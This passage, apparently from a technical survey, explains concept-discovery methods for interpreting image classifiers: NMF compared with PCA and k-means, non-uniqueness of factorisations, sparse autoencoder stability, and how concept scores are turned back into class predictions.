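ICE or CRAFT would probably not reveal such a rule. Both illustrate a concept with the images that score highest for it, and in images of malignant lesions without a patch, a viewer would see only the lesions. According to Hesse and colleagues, most concept discovery methods have this bias towards presence because they search for high activation. ReLU adds to the difficulty because it maps every negative input to zero, so a strongly suppressed channel is indistinguishable from one that had nothing to respond to.

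### Cancellation in the head

Even if activations did add up perfectly, the head could still subtract a concept's contribution from a class score. With ICE's linear head, Zhang and colleagues compute a concept's weight for a class by multiplying the concept's direction by the class weights, channel by channel, and summing the results. The class weights can be negative, so the concept's weight can be too.

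Suppose the weights for a furry animal class are (−1, 0.5, 2). The grass direction (2, 1, 0) then has a weight of −1.5, and the fur direction (0, 1, 2) has a weight of 4.5. An image with average scores of 1 for grass and 0.5 for fur has a logit of −1.5 + 2.25 = 0.75, plus the constant. Grass and fur both add to the image's activations, but grass lowers the logit while fur raises it.

That is easy to report to a user, but it is harder to notice when weights of opposite sign cancel within a single concept. If the class weights for the first two channels were 1 and −2, the grass direction would have a weight of 2 − 2 = 0, and the concept would look irrelevant although the head uses both channels. Non-negativity does not separate channels with opposite effects, because the factorisation depends only on which channels are active together.

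### One problem under three constraints

The face experiment compared three methods that look quite different, but they are versions of one problem. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues describe them all as dictionary learning, which means finding a set of directions (the dictionary) and a way of combining them that rebuilds the data. All three minimise the same squared error ‖A − SP‖² and differ in what they allow:

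| Method | Constraint | What two directions can rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of S contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Two points |
| PCA | The rows of P have length 1 and are at right angles | A flat plane |
| NMF | S and P contain no negative numbers | A wedge with its tip at zero |

PCA also usually subtracts the average of the data first, so its plane passes through the average and not necessarily through zero.

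An example with two channels is enough to show the difference. Suppose five positions have activations (2, 1), (4, 2), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3). The first two show one pattern at different strengths, the next two show another, and the last is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 2).

K-means with two clusters has its lowest error when it groups (2, 1) with (1, 2) and puts the other three together. The centres are (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 3), which point in the same direction from zero, so the clusters separate weak activations from strong ones instead of separating the two patterns.

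PCA subtracts the average, (2.4, 2.4), and finds the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to scaling. The first measures overall strength and the second measures channel 1 against channel 2. To rebuild (2, 1), PCA starts from the average, subtracts 0.9 × (1, 1) and adds 0.5 × (1, −1). This reconstructs the position exactly, but represents its single pure pattern as two corrections to an average.

NMF can use (2, 1) and (1, 2) as its directions. All five points lie inside the wedge between them or on its edges, so the error is zero, and the scores show which pattern is present and how strongly. But any wider wedge that contains this one, including the one between the two axes, also gives zero error, so the error gives no reason to prefer the narrow one.

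Zhang and colleagues draw a similar picture with "mouth" on one axis and "eyes" on the other. They argue that PCA's second direction is meaningless because it points towards negative values, that k-means may return several clusters with similar directions, and that NMF avoids both problems. The drawing is helpful, but it depends on the assumption that recognisable concepts lie along non-negative directions, which is the point in dispute.

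PCA has two further weaknesses. Fel and colleagues note that it can overlook a concept that hardly varies. If every photograph in a class shows a dog's head, that concept becomes part of the average, which PCA subtracts. PCA can also rebuild activations that the network could never produce. For the points (5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0), the best single PCA direction is (1, −1), and it rebuilds (5, 0) as roughly (4.17, −0.83). A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the classifier head would receive a value unlike any it saw in training.

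### Three methods on three networks

Fel and colleagues tested the three methods on the penultimate layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. That count presumably includes crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class. Each cell below gives the values for the three networks in that order.

| Method | Relative error (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | Distribution distance (lower is better) |
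|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 |
| NMF | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| K-means | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 |

The order in the error column follows from the constraints. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem guarantees that no other method with the same number of directions can have a lower squared error than PCA. If the activations are non-negative, every k-means solution is also a permissible NMF solution, because the average of non-negative rows is non-negative. The lowest NMF error must therefore lie between those of PCA and k-means. In the experiment, requiring non-negativity adds little error. NMF's error is only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than PCA's, while that of k-means is 0.11 or 0.12 higher. All three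 errors are large, however. A relative error of 0.57 on ResNet-50 means that the residual is more than half the size of the activations, and how much this matters depends on whether the head uses what is missing.

The paper defines sparsity as the share of scores that are not zero, but the numbers only make sense as the share that are zero. K-means always uses exactly one concept per row, so its value of 0.95 implies 20 concepts, 19 of them at zero. On that reading, NMF uses about 11 of 20 concepts for an average row in ResNet-50, and six or seven in the other two networks. Fel and colleagues call this moderately sparse and consider it an advantage for images that contain several things, but an explanation with eleven concepts is still long. It is also debatable whether higher sparsity is always better, since k-means scores highest because it is restricted to one concept per row, and the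 same restriction makes it much less accurate.

The out-of-distribution score measures how far a reconstruction is from the nearest real activation. NMF ties with k-means on two networks and does worse than it on EfficientNetV2. PCA is worst on all three, as expected from its negative values, though it is barely worse on MobileNetV2 (0.16 against 0.15). The last column measures how far the whole cloud of reconstructions would have to move to match the cloud of activations. K-means does poorly on MobileNetV2, where it collapses the cloud to a few centres. NMF is best on EfficientNetV2, but PCA does better than NMF on ResNet-50.

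Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance, and it also scores better than PCA in the stability column. Their conclusion seems fair for someone who wants reasonable reconstructions and some zeros. But ten classes is a small sample, and none of the columns measures whether the directions are parts.

### Activations below zero

All of this assumes a ReLU. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, can have negative activations. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) attributes these to GELU, but GELU is only part of the reason. A standard transformer block ends by adding the output of a linear layer to the block's input, and both can contain negative values. In Hesse and colleagues' experiment, the average activation in the transformer ViT-B/16 was −0.14 even on the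 images that activated each channel most.

Plain NMF cannot represent negative numbers, so the closest it can get to −3 is zero. Replacing all negative activations with zero throws away information that the head uses. Adding a constant to every activation would mean that zero no longer indicates that nothing is there. A third option is to split each channel into two columns, one for positive values and the other for the sizes of negative ones. When Hoyer factorised patches of natural images in this form, plain NMF returned round blobs. The expected edges and lines appeared only after he required a sparseness of 0.85 for the scores.

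Recent work mostly relaxes the constraint instead. Semi-NMF keeps the scores non-negative but lets the directions have any sign (*A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, 2025). Convex NMF, which the video-transformer paper uses, accepts negative inputs but builds one of the two factors from weighted averages of the data. In its standard form, these are averages over examples, so each direction is a blend of activations that the network produced. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses both variants on four large vision models because plain NMF does not apply to them. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares concepts between ResNets and vision transformers. It keeps the scores non-negative for both kinds of network and computes the scores for new images with non-negative least squares, as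 ICE and CRAFT do.

Semi-NMF keeps the scores non-negative but allows negative entries in the directions, so it loses much of the original argument for non-negativity. In the two-channel example, the directions (3, −1) and (−1, 3) also rebuild all five points with non-negative scores. The point (2, 1) is 0.875 times the first plus 0.625 times the second. Each direction now cancels some of what the other contributes, which non-negativity was meant to prevent. The scores can still be read as amounts, but the constraints no longer favour directions that represent parts.

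Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) are more optimistic about semi-NMF. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, they apply it to language models and argue that it retains the interpretability of NMF. Their directions steered the models' text towards a chosen concept better than those of sparse autoencoders. But they also set all but the largest entries of each direction to zero, so this success may not be due to non-negative scores alone.

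Sparse autoencoders are the main alternative. A small network computes the scores, a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of them at zero, and the directions can usually contain both positive and negative values. *Archetypal SAE* notes that sparse autoencoders can learn from data in batches, which NMF solvers typically cannot do, and this makes them attractive for very large collections.

Transformers pose another obstacle besides negative numbers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) tests a method that fixes the concept scores in advance using language and learns only the directions, so it can run on transformer tokens without modification. Reconstruction accuracy was 0.98, but the maps of where each concept occurred were diffuse and looked more like a general heatmap than the outlines of parts. The paper reports this as a negative result. In a transformer, every layer mixes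 information from the whole image into each token, and the prediction passes through a separate classification token instead of an average over positions. A patch's score, whether positive or negative, therefore may not describe what is visible in that patch.

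## Whether the concepts are unique and reproducible

The same activations can have several equally good factorisations, even on a ReLU network, where plain NMF needs no modification. An explanation in terms of stripes and grass is much less useful if another run would produce two different concepts with the same reconstruction error.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because renumbering the concepts or doubling a direction while halving its scores doesn't change what the concepts represent. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call an exact factorisation unique if all others differ from it only in order and scale. Scale matters only when comparing concepts with each other. For example, comparing a score of 2 for grass with a score of 1 for fur means little unless the two directions have the same length.

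### Two explanations of the same activations

The serious kind of ambiguity already appears with three positions and two concepts.

| Position | Activations | Scores for (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) | Scores for (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 3) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The directions (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) reconstruct all nine activations exactly, and so do (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Position 1 shows a single concept with the first pair but a mixture of two with the second. Infinitely many pairs in between, such as (2.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 2.5), also reconstruct the activations exactly.

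The choice of directions changes the explanation. Suppose the class weights are (1, 0, −1), so that position 1 adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the class score. With the narrower pair, one concept contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. With the wider pair, one contributes 2 and the other −1, so a user would conclude that the position also contains evidence against the class. We can't use the head to choose between the pairs, because it receives the same activations either way.

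The earlier four-position example, with activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2), (2, 2, 2) and (4, 2, 0), has only one solution with two concepts. Grass appears alone at position 1 and fur appears alone at position 2, so the wedge between the two concept directions must extend at least to (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). It can't extend further without making channel 3 or channel 1 negative. In the new example, the data extend only to (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), so non-negativity allows one direction to lie anywhere from (2, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 0) and the other anywhere from (1, 1, 2) to (0, 1, 3).

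Gillis and Rajkó show that a factorisation into two concepts is unique if and only if each concept has a position where its score is positive and the other's is zero, and a channel where its direction is positive and the other's is zero. The concepts with directions (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have such positions but no such channels, while those with directions (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) have such channels but no such positions.

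More data can determine the concepts uniquely, though sometimes only one of them. If a fourth position had activations (3, 1, 0), one direction would have to be (3, 1, 0), but the other could still lie anywhere between (1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 3). Gillis and Rajkó call this partial identifiability. So some concepts from a run may be trustworthy even if others are not.

### What the theory guarantees

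Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, extended the picture of the wedge to any number of concepts. The non-negative mixtures of r directions form a cone, and NMF looks for a cone that contains all the data and stays within the region where every channel is non-negative. They proved that only one cone fits if, roughly, some of the data are spread across the boundaries of that region. They also constructed image collections for which NMF finds the correct parts. In these collections, each part has some pixels to itself and the parts occur in all combinations, which are demanding conditions for ordinary photographs to meet.

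Many later results use a condition called separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces it to hyperspectral imaging, where it means that each material has a pixel containing nothing else. If both the scores and the directions are separable, the factorisation is unique. For a classifier, this would require every concept to have a position where it occurs alone and a channel that responds to no other concept. Gillis and Rajkó note that most data sets don't satisfy this.

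A weaker condition, "sufficiently scattered", doesn't require pure examples. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) credits it to Huang and colleagues. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), the data only have to be spread widely enough to touch every face of the non-negative region. But *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) says both tables are unlikely to satisfy the condition in practice, and gives imaging as an example where one of them often fails. Checking the condition is also NP-hard in general.

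The factorisation is not unique if one direction is positive in every channel where another is positive, which is much simpler to check. One can then subtract a little of the second direction from the first without making anything negative, for example (2, 1, 1) − 0.25 × (1, 1, 2) = (1.75, 0.75, 0.5). Raising the second concept's score by 0.25 for each unit of the first concept's score restores the original activations. The same argument applies to the columns of scores. By this criterion, CRAFT should be more prone to non-uniqueness than ICE because its pooled activations contain fewer zeros, although its small crops make a concept more likely to occur alone.

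These theorems all assume a zero residual. On ResNet-50, NMF's residual was more than half the size of the activations, so the theorems are at best a rough guide to real networks.

One response is to add a preference to the objective. Sparse NMF favours zeros, and minimum-volume NMF favours the narrowest cone. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* lists both as remedies, and the CRAFT paper also describes sparsity and regularisation as promising. But in the three-position example, the two preferences give different answers. The narrowest cone has the directions (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), while a preference for zeros in the directions selects (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Either preference would give a reproducible answer, but the preference, rather than the network, would determine that answer.

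### Hard to solve and ambiguous

Non-uniqueness is a separate problem from the difficulty of the computation. The standard proof that NMF is NP-hard, in Vavasis's *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (2007), concerns exact factorisations and lets the rank grow with the table. For any fixed rank, *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the table.

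Real activations need the best approximation instead of an exact fit, which is harder to find. Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that finding the best approximation is NP-hard even with two concepts and modest whole numbers in the table. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness for two concepts a few weeks earlier. Unless P = NP, no efficient solver can guarantee the best approximation for every table.

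The three-position example is easy to solve but has infinitely many solutions. Another table may have a single best factorisation that the solver never finds. A user who reruns the method may get different concepts in either case, but comparing the runs' reconstruction errors can help identify the cause. If the errors clearly differ, at least one run failed to reach the best factorisation. If the errors are practically equal but the directions differ, the activations don't determine the concepts.

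Agreement between runs is weaker evidence about uniqueness than disagreement. Gillis and Rajkó point out that restarting from different guesses can help detect non-uniqueness but will not generally find all the alternative factorisations. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that the set of exact factorisations of a table can be arbitrarily complicated.

### The same class, different photographs

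In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues measured how much the concepts change when the images change. They extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the concepts across subsets with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. This similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the concepts or the length of their vectors.

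*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ImageNet pictures of ambulances and recreational vehicles and on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images. Lower scores are better, so they are presumably one minus the similarity. All three columns report results for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, but the third network is EfficientNetV2 in Fel and colleagues' column and DenseNet-201 in the other two.

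| Method | Fel and colleagues, ImageNet | Hossain and colleagues, ImageNet | Hossain and colleagues, HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.04 / 0.03 |
| NMF | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.09 / 0.11 |
| PCA | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.28 / 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.33 / 0.39 |

In all nine comparisons, k-means ranks first, NMF second and PCA last. On ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues' scores correspond to angles of roughly 23 degrees for k-means, 31 for NMF and 52 for PCA. PCA comes last even though it normally has a unique solution for any given table. A unique solution can still be unstable, because when two directions account for almost the same amount of variation, a small change in the images can rotate both of them.

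It is less clear that 0.14 is a good score. Non-negative directions can't point opposite ways, so even unrelated ones look fairly similar. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, although the many zeros in real directions should lower this figure. In the three-position example, (2, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0) have a similarity of 0.90, and so do (1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 3). The two rival explanations would thus score 0.10, better than NMF did on any of Fel and colleagues' three networks. The explanation could therefore change considerably between runs even with scores like these.

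The same problem probably makes k-means look better than it is. Its centres are averages of activations, so they all tend to share what the activations have in common. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured this effect in DINOv2, a vision transformer. The k-means centres had an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, which fell to about zero when they subtracted the average activation.

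In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee of returning a unique solution. They find the low variance between runs somewhat reassuring. But the experiments they cite for this measure how the class score changes as they add or remove concepts, and don't compare the concept directions. Different concepts can produce very similar predictions, and in the three-position example the predictions are identical.

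### Starting guess, rank, layer and images

According to the CRAFT paper, the scikit-learn solver that ICE uses computes its starting guess from the data with a singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA. Repeated runs on the same images therefore start from nearly the same guess, so their agreement is weak evidence that no other solutions exist. Varying the starting guess and the images separately is a better check.

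The rank, or number of concepts, matters more. With three concepts, even the four-position example no longer has a unique answer, because it can also be fitted exactly by making each concept just one channel, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Zhang and colleagues tried a range of ranks and CRAFT has a default, but Hossain and colleagues use an explicit rule. For each rank k from 6 to 16, they take the top 10% of image patches for each concept i and compute D_i, the share of these patches that come from the concept's most common class. They then choose the rank with the highest value of

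Score(k) = (1/k) Σ_i D_i − P_k

where P_k is a penalty that applies if the concepts that distinguish between classes cover those classes unevenly. This makes sense for their purpose, which is to build a new classifier on top of the concepts. As a way to explain an existing classifier, it has an obvious bias. Wheels appear on both ambulances and recreational vehicles, so a perfectly good wheel concept would lower the score. The rule also needs at least two classes, whereas ICE and CRAFT factorise one class at a time.

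The rule does not take reproducibility into account. Testing stability at each rank would not take long, since one ICE fit takes a couple of minutes. Choosing the most stable rank would not be enough, though, because a single concept close to the average activation would probably be very stable but give the user almost no information.

The choice of layer involves a similar conflict. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues note that earlier work generally chose a deep layer without quantitative or theoretical justification. They ran their measures on four successive blocks of ResNet-50, and the overall trend favoured the last. But the CRAFT paper warns that the choice of layer critically affects which concepts emerge, because deep layers merge things that were distinct earlier. A layer that has merged two things may well be easier to summarise reproducibly, so good scores at the last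 layer are a reason to trust the summary of that layer, but not to think that its concepts are the clearest.

The images determine which concepts occur alone, as the added position (3, 1, 0) did in the example. The CRAFT paper warns that explanations may be worse when few images of a class are available. The stability scores above come from subsets of 1,000 images, so they don't show how stable the concepts would be with the 50 or so images that a user with a rare class may have.

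### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have the form A = SP + E, but their small network computes the scores in one step instead of solving a least-squares problem for each row:

S = σ(AW + b)

Here σ sets negative values to zero. A common version, TopK, keeps only the K largest scores in each row. Training adjusts W, b and the directions P together to reduce the error. SAEs also tend to have far more concepts. ICE and CRAFT typically fit a few dozen per class, whereas *Archetypal SAE* trains dictionaries on all of ImageNet, usually with five times as many concepts as channels.

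Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder that differ only in the random seed can find quite different concepts. In one example from *Archetypal SAE*, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another; the closest match had a similarity of 0.58. *Archetypal SAE* addresses this by making every direction a weighted average of points from a fixed set, in practice 32,000 k-means centres of the activations. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows small departures from these averages.

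The table compares the methods on DINOv2. R² is the percentage of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Stability is the similarity between runs, so this time higher is better.

| Method | R² | Stability | Recovery of known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 83.9 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
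| RA-SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the right answer was known. The researchers made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, gave each method as many concepts as there were objects, and checked whether some concept was active exactly when a given object was present. If the objects are equally common, a concept that is never active would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so most of these results are poor. Convex NMF has slightly the highest stability in the table but the worst recovery, so a method can evidently return the same wrong concepts every time.

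Brzozowski and Chung dispute the stability figure for archetypal SAEs because all the archetypal runs started from the same k-means centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. In their test on a small language model, Pythia-160m, archetypal runs with a shared start stayed at a distance of zero throughout training. With random starts, they ended about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The constraint therefore did not bring independent runs closer together, and if anything slowed their convergence. This seems a decisive objection to the stability claim, at least for language models, but it doesn't affect the recovery results, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits.

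The table is not enough to show that NMF is the safe choice. Its semi-NMF and convex NMF variants use 2,000 concepts and are trained by gradient descent on a transformer, so they have little in common with a 20-concept fit to one class on ResNet-50. These variants are stable, but their reconstruction is also much worse.

*Aligned Training* (2026) changes the training method to make SAEs more reproducible, and reports better agreement between seeds on the language model Gemma 2 2B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A large share of the concepts recurred across seeds for the real model, but a much smaller share did for the random one, so reproducibility can help separate learned structure from noise. The paper also found that concepts that do not recur can still receive plausible explanations,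 so a concept that is easy to name may be an accident of one run.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the one-step calculation of scores with a separate optimisation for each sample, repeated before every update of the directions. This made the directions and the scores more consistent across seeds on both vision and language models. The procedure is close to the alternating algorithm that NMF already uses. The slow per-sample optimisation that SAEs were designed to avoid may therefore help make a factorisation reproducible.

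## Turning concepts back into a prediction

Whichever concepts a run happens to find, multiplying their scores by the directions gives activations again, and the head can turn these into a prediction. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean by "invertible". The concept version of a classifier processes an image x in four steps:

1. The encoder computes the activations A = g(x).
2. Non-negative least squares finds the scores S, with P fixed.
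3. Multiplying S by P gives the reconstruction.
4. The head computes the prediction h(SP).

The original classifier goes straight from A to h(A), so the two predictions can differ only because SP lacks the residual E.

The factorisation is only partly "invertible", because converting scores to activations and back recovers the scores exactly, but converting activations to scores and back can change the activations. With the grass direction (2, 1, 0) and the fur direction (0, 1, 2), the scores 0.75 and 0.25 give the activations (1.5, 1, 0.5), and fitting those activations returns 0.75 and 0.25. But the activations (1, 2, 0) get the same two scores, so they are also reconstructed as (1.5, 1, 0.5). *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this using the cone that the directions span, which contains every reconstruction. Activations inside the cone are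 unchanged, while those outside it are replaced by the nearest point in the cone.

### No way back to pixels

The return trip also stops at the activations. Recovering the image would mean inverting the encoder, which ICE doesn't attempt.

Some networks do allow a layer's input to be recovered from its output. In *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018), each block splits its input into two halves, x and y, and outputs y and x + F(y), where F is a stack of convolutions and ReLUs. If x = 3, y = 2 and F(y) = y², the outputs are 2 and 7. To undo the block without inverting F, one computes F(2) = 4 from the unchanged half and subtracts it from 7 to get x = 3. One version matched ResNet-50's error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, but with 181 million parameters instead of 26 million. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) recovered small images from the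 last block of a 110-layer invertible network with an error of around 10⁻⁶.

Exact recovery of this kind requires a network designed for it, whereas ICE works on ordinary classifiers. Even with such a network, exact recovery might not help with concepts. Jacobsen and colleagues found that their inverse was very sensitive to small changes over a large part of the space, so an image recovered from SP might look nothing like the original.

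In an ordinary network, many images can produce similar activations, so at best one can generate a plausible image from them. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce natural-looking pictures from the last grid of activations. When the generated pictures were run through the classifier, ResNet-50's top class matched that of the original image 63% of the time, but only 22% when the generator received pooled activations.

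The generator can also show what a concept contributes. Neukirch and colleagues generated pictures before and after reducing one concept to 25% of its strength, using the same random seed, and compared them. For the indigo bunting, a bird, reducing one concept mainly changed the sky, another the bird's head and breast, and a third the branches. But these pictures partly reflect what the generator has learned about natural images. ICE doesn't need a generator to turn concepts back into a prediction.

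### Splitting a logit

If only average pooling and a dense layer follow the chosen layer, the prediction splits neatly by concept. Write pool(A) for the average of the rows of A over one image's positions, w for the class weights and b for the constant. The logit is

pool(A)w + b

Replacing A with SP + E gives

pool(SP)w + pool(E)w + b

Because pooling is linear, pool(SP) = pool(S)P. Therefore

logit = pool(S)Pw + pool(E)w + b

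The list Pw contains one weight per concept. In the four-position example, if a class has weights w = (1, 0, −0.5) and b = 0, grass has the weight 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × (−0.5) = 2, and fur has the weight 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1. The mean scores are 1 for grass and 0.5 for fur, so the logit is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. Applying w to the mean activations, (2, 1.5, 1), gives the same result, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

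That example has no residual. If the real activations in channel 3 were on average 0.4 higher than the reconstruction, the mean residual would be (0, 0, 0.4). This would lower the original classifier's output by 0.2, to 1.3, while the concept version would still output 1.5.

In practice, the solver would assign some of that extra activation to fur. But even the best fit can leave out something the head uses. For the position (1, 2, 0), the residual is (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The two concepts contribute 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, but the position's actual contribution is 1. The residual contributes the remaining −0.25. Least squares makes this residual orthogonal to both concept directions, but not to the class weights, which the fit does not use.

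*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* points out that with a linear head, a small reconstruction error limits how far the logit can move. It can move by at most the length of the mean residual times the length of w, which is 0.4 × 1.12 = 0.45 in the example above. This guarantee is weak when the class weights are large, and Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) argue in *FACE* that a small error can still change the prediction.

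### The same weights for every image

The weights in Pw do not depend on the image. Grass has a weight of 2 for this class in every photograph, and only its score changes. Zhang and colleagues consider this a major advantage over ACE, whose concept weights can differ from one image to another. A user can learn once that grass counts in favour of the class and apply that to any picture, as long as the directions stay the same.

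An earlier cut breaks this rule because the head then contains ReLUs. To see why, put one ReLU between the class weights and the pooling in the example:

| Position | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Effect per unit of a small increase in grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

At position 2 the ReLU outputs zero, and adding a little more grass doesn't change that. In an image where every position looked like position 2, grass would have no weight.

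For such layers, ICE averages the effect over the positions of all the sampled images. Here the averages are 1.5 for grass and −0.75 for fur. Multiplying these weights by the mean scores gives 1.5 − 0.375 = 1.125, but the actual output is 1.75, so the contributions no longer add up to the prediction. The average weights describe a typical image at best.

The method remains invertible when the network is cut at an earlier layer. The head can process SP at any layer, and in this example it would return exactly 1.75 because the residual is zero. Fel and colleagues therefore define concept importance in general by how h(SP) responds to changes in the scores, and treat the linear head as a special case.

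### What ACE could not check

ACE has no way to turn concepts back into activations, so Ghorbani and colleagues had to test its concepts by making new images. They pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image and ran the result through the network. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. This is strong evidence that a few concepts can be enough for some classes, but the test does not measure how much of a particular photograph's score they account for.

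ICE compares the original model with its concept version by subtracting one prediction from the other. In the example with a residual, the concept version is off by 0.2. Measured over many images, such differences indicate how closely the two models agree. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user could also set a required level of agreement first and let the software choose settings such as the rank.

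ACE ranks concepts for a whole class, while the linear identity also explains single predictions. The logit of 1.3 is the sum of 2 from grass, −0.5 from fur and −0.2 from the residual. The same split works at each position. Class activation mapping would give position 3 of the original example a value of 1, which is weak evidence for the class. Splitting that value by concept shows that grass adds 2 and fur subtracts 1.

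Any list of concept contributions should include the residual. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* lets each concept span several directions and treats whatever lies at right angles to all of them as one more component with its own contribution. The contributions then add up to the logit exactly, apart from the constant. An ICE explanation that shows only the concepts omits the residual, so readers can't tell whether it was large.

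An exact sum doesn't show that the parts are the right ones, though. The two factorisations in the three-position example gave the same total for position 1 but split it differently.

### Deploying the concept version

If the concept version predicts well enough, it can replace the original model's final layers. Zhang and colleagues propose this wherever accurate explanations matter. They report a 2–5% loss in accuracy with 30 or more concepts. The explanation then covers everything the new head uses, because the head no longer receives the residual.

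The accuracy figure needs some caution because the evaluation considered only the top five classes as candidates, each with its own factorisation. If these were the original network's top five, which seems likely, the concept version still needed that network to supply the shortlist. The encoder also remains as opaque as before.

Concept bottleneck models compute concept scores and train a new head to predict the class from them. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), for example, extracts concepts from a trained network and uses a multimodal language model to describe them. It then rebuilds each image's representation from a few of these concepts and trains a linear layer on the result. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* objects that once the head is replaced, the explained model is no longer the deployed one. This objection is serious for someone auditing a system already in use,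 but it hardly matters to someone still choosing which model to deploy.

### A graph of concepts

The graph-based concept bottleneck model (G-CBM), introduced by Hossain and colleagues in 2026, takes the same idea further. It keeps a trained encoder fixed and, like CRAFT, factorises the activations of image patches. The patches measure 70 × 70 pixels and overlap by half. Unlike ICE and CRAFT, G-CBM uses one set of directions for all classes.

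For a new image, the model computes each patch's concept scores by non-negative least squares and sets those below a threshold to zero. It then builds one node per concept by averaging the patches' activations, weighted by their scores for that concept, and applying a GELU. A graph attention network updates each node with information from all the others, in learned proportions. The model averages the updated nodes, and a final dense layer predicts the class. Training adjusts only the graph network and this last layer.

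The nodes contain the original activations instead of the reconstruction. A patch with activations (1, 2, 0) and a grass score of 0.75 adds 0.75 × (1, 2, 0) = (0.75, 1.5, 0) to the grass node, before averaging. Its grass component in the reconstruction would be 0.75 × (2, 1, 0) = (1.5, 0.75, 0). The concepts determine how the model groups the activations, but information that NMF left in the residual can still reach the new head. With ResNet-50, ten nodes hold 20,480 numbers, ten times as many as the original dense layer receives, so "bottleneck" is a misleading name for this step.

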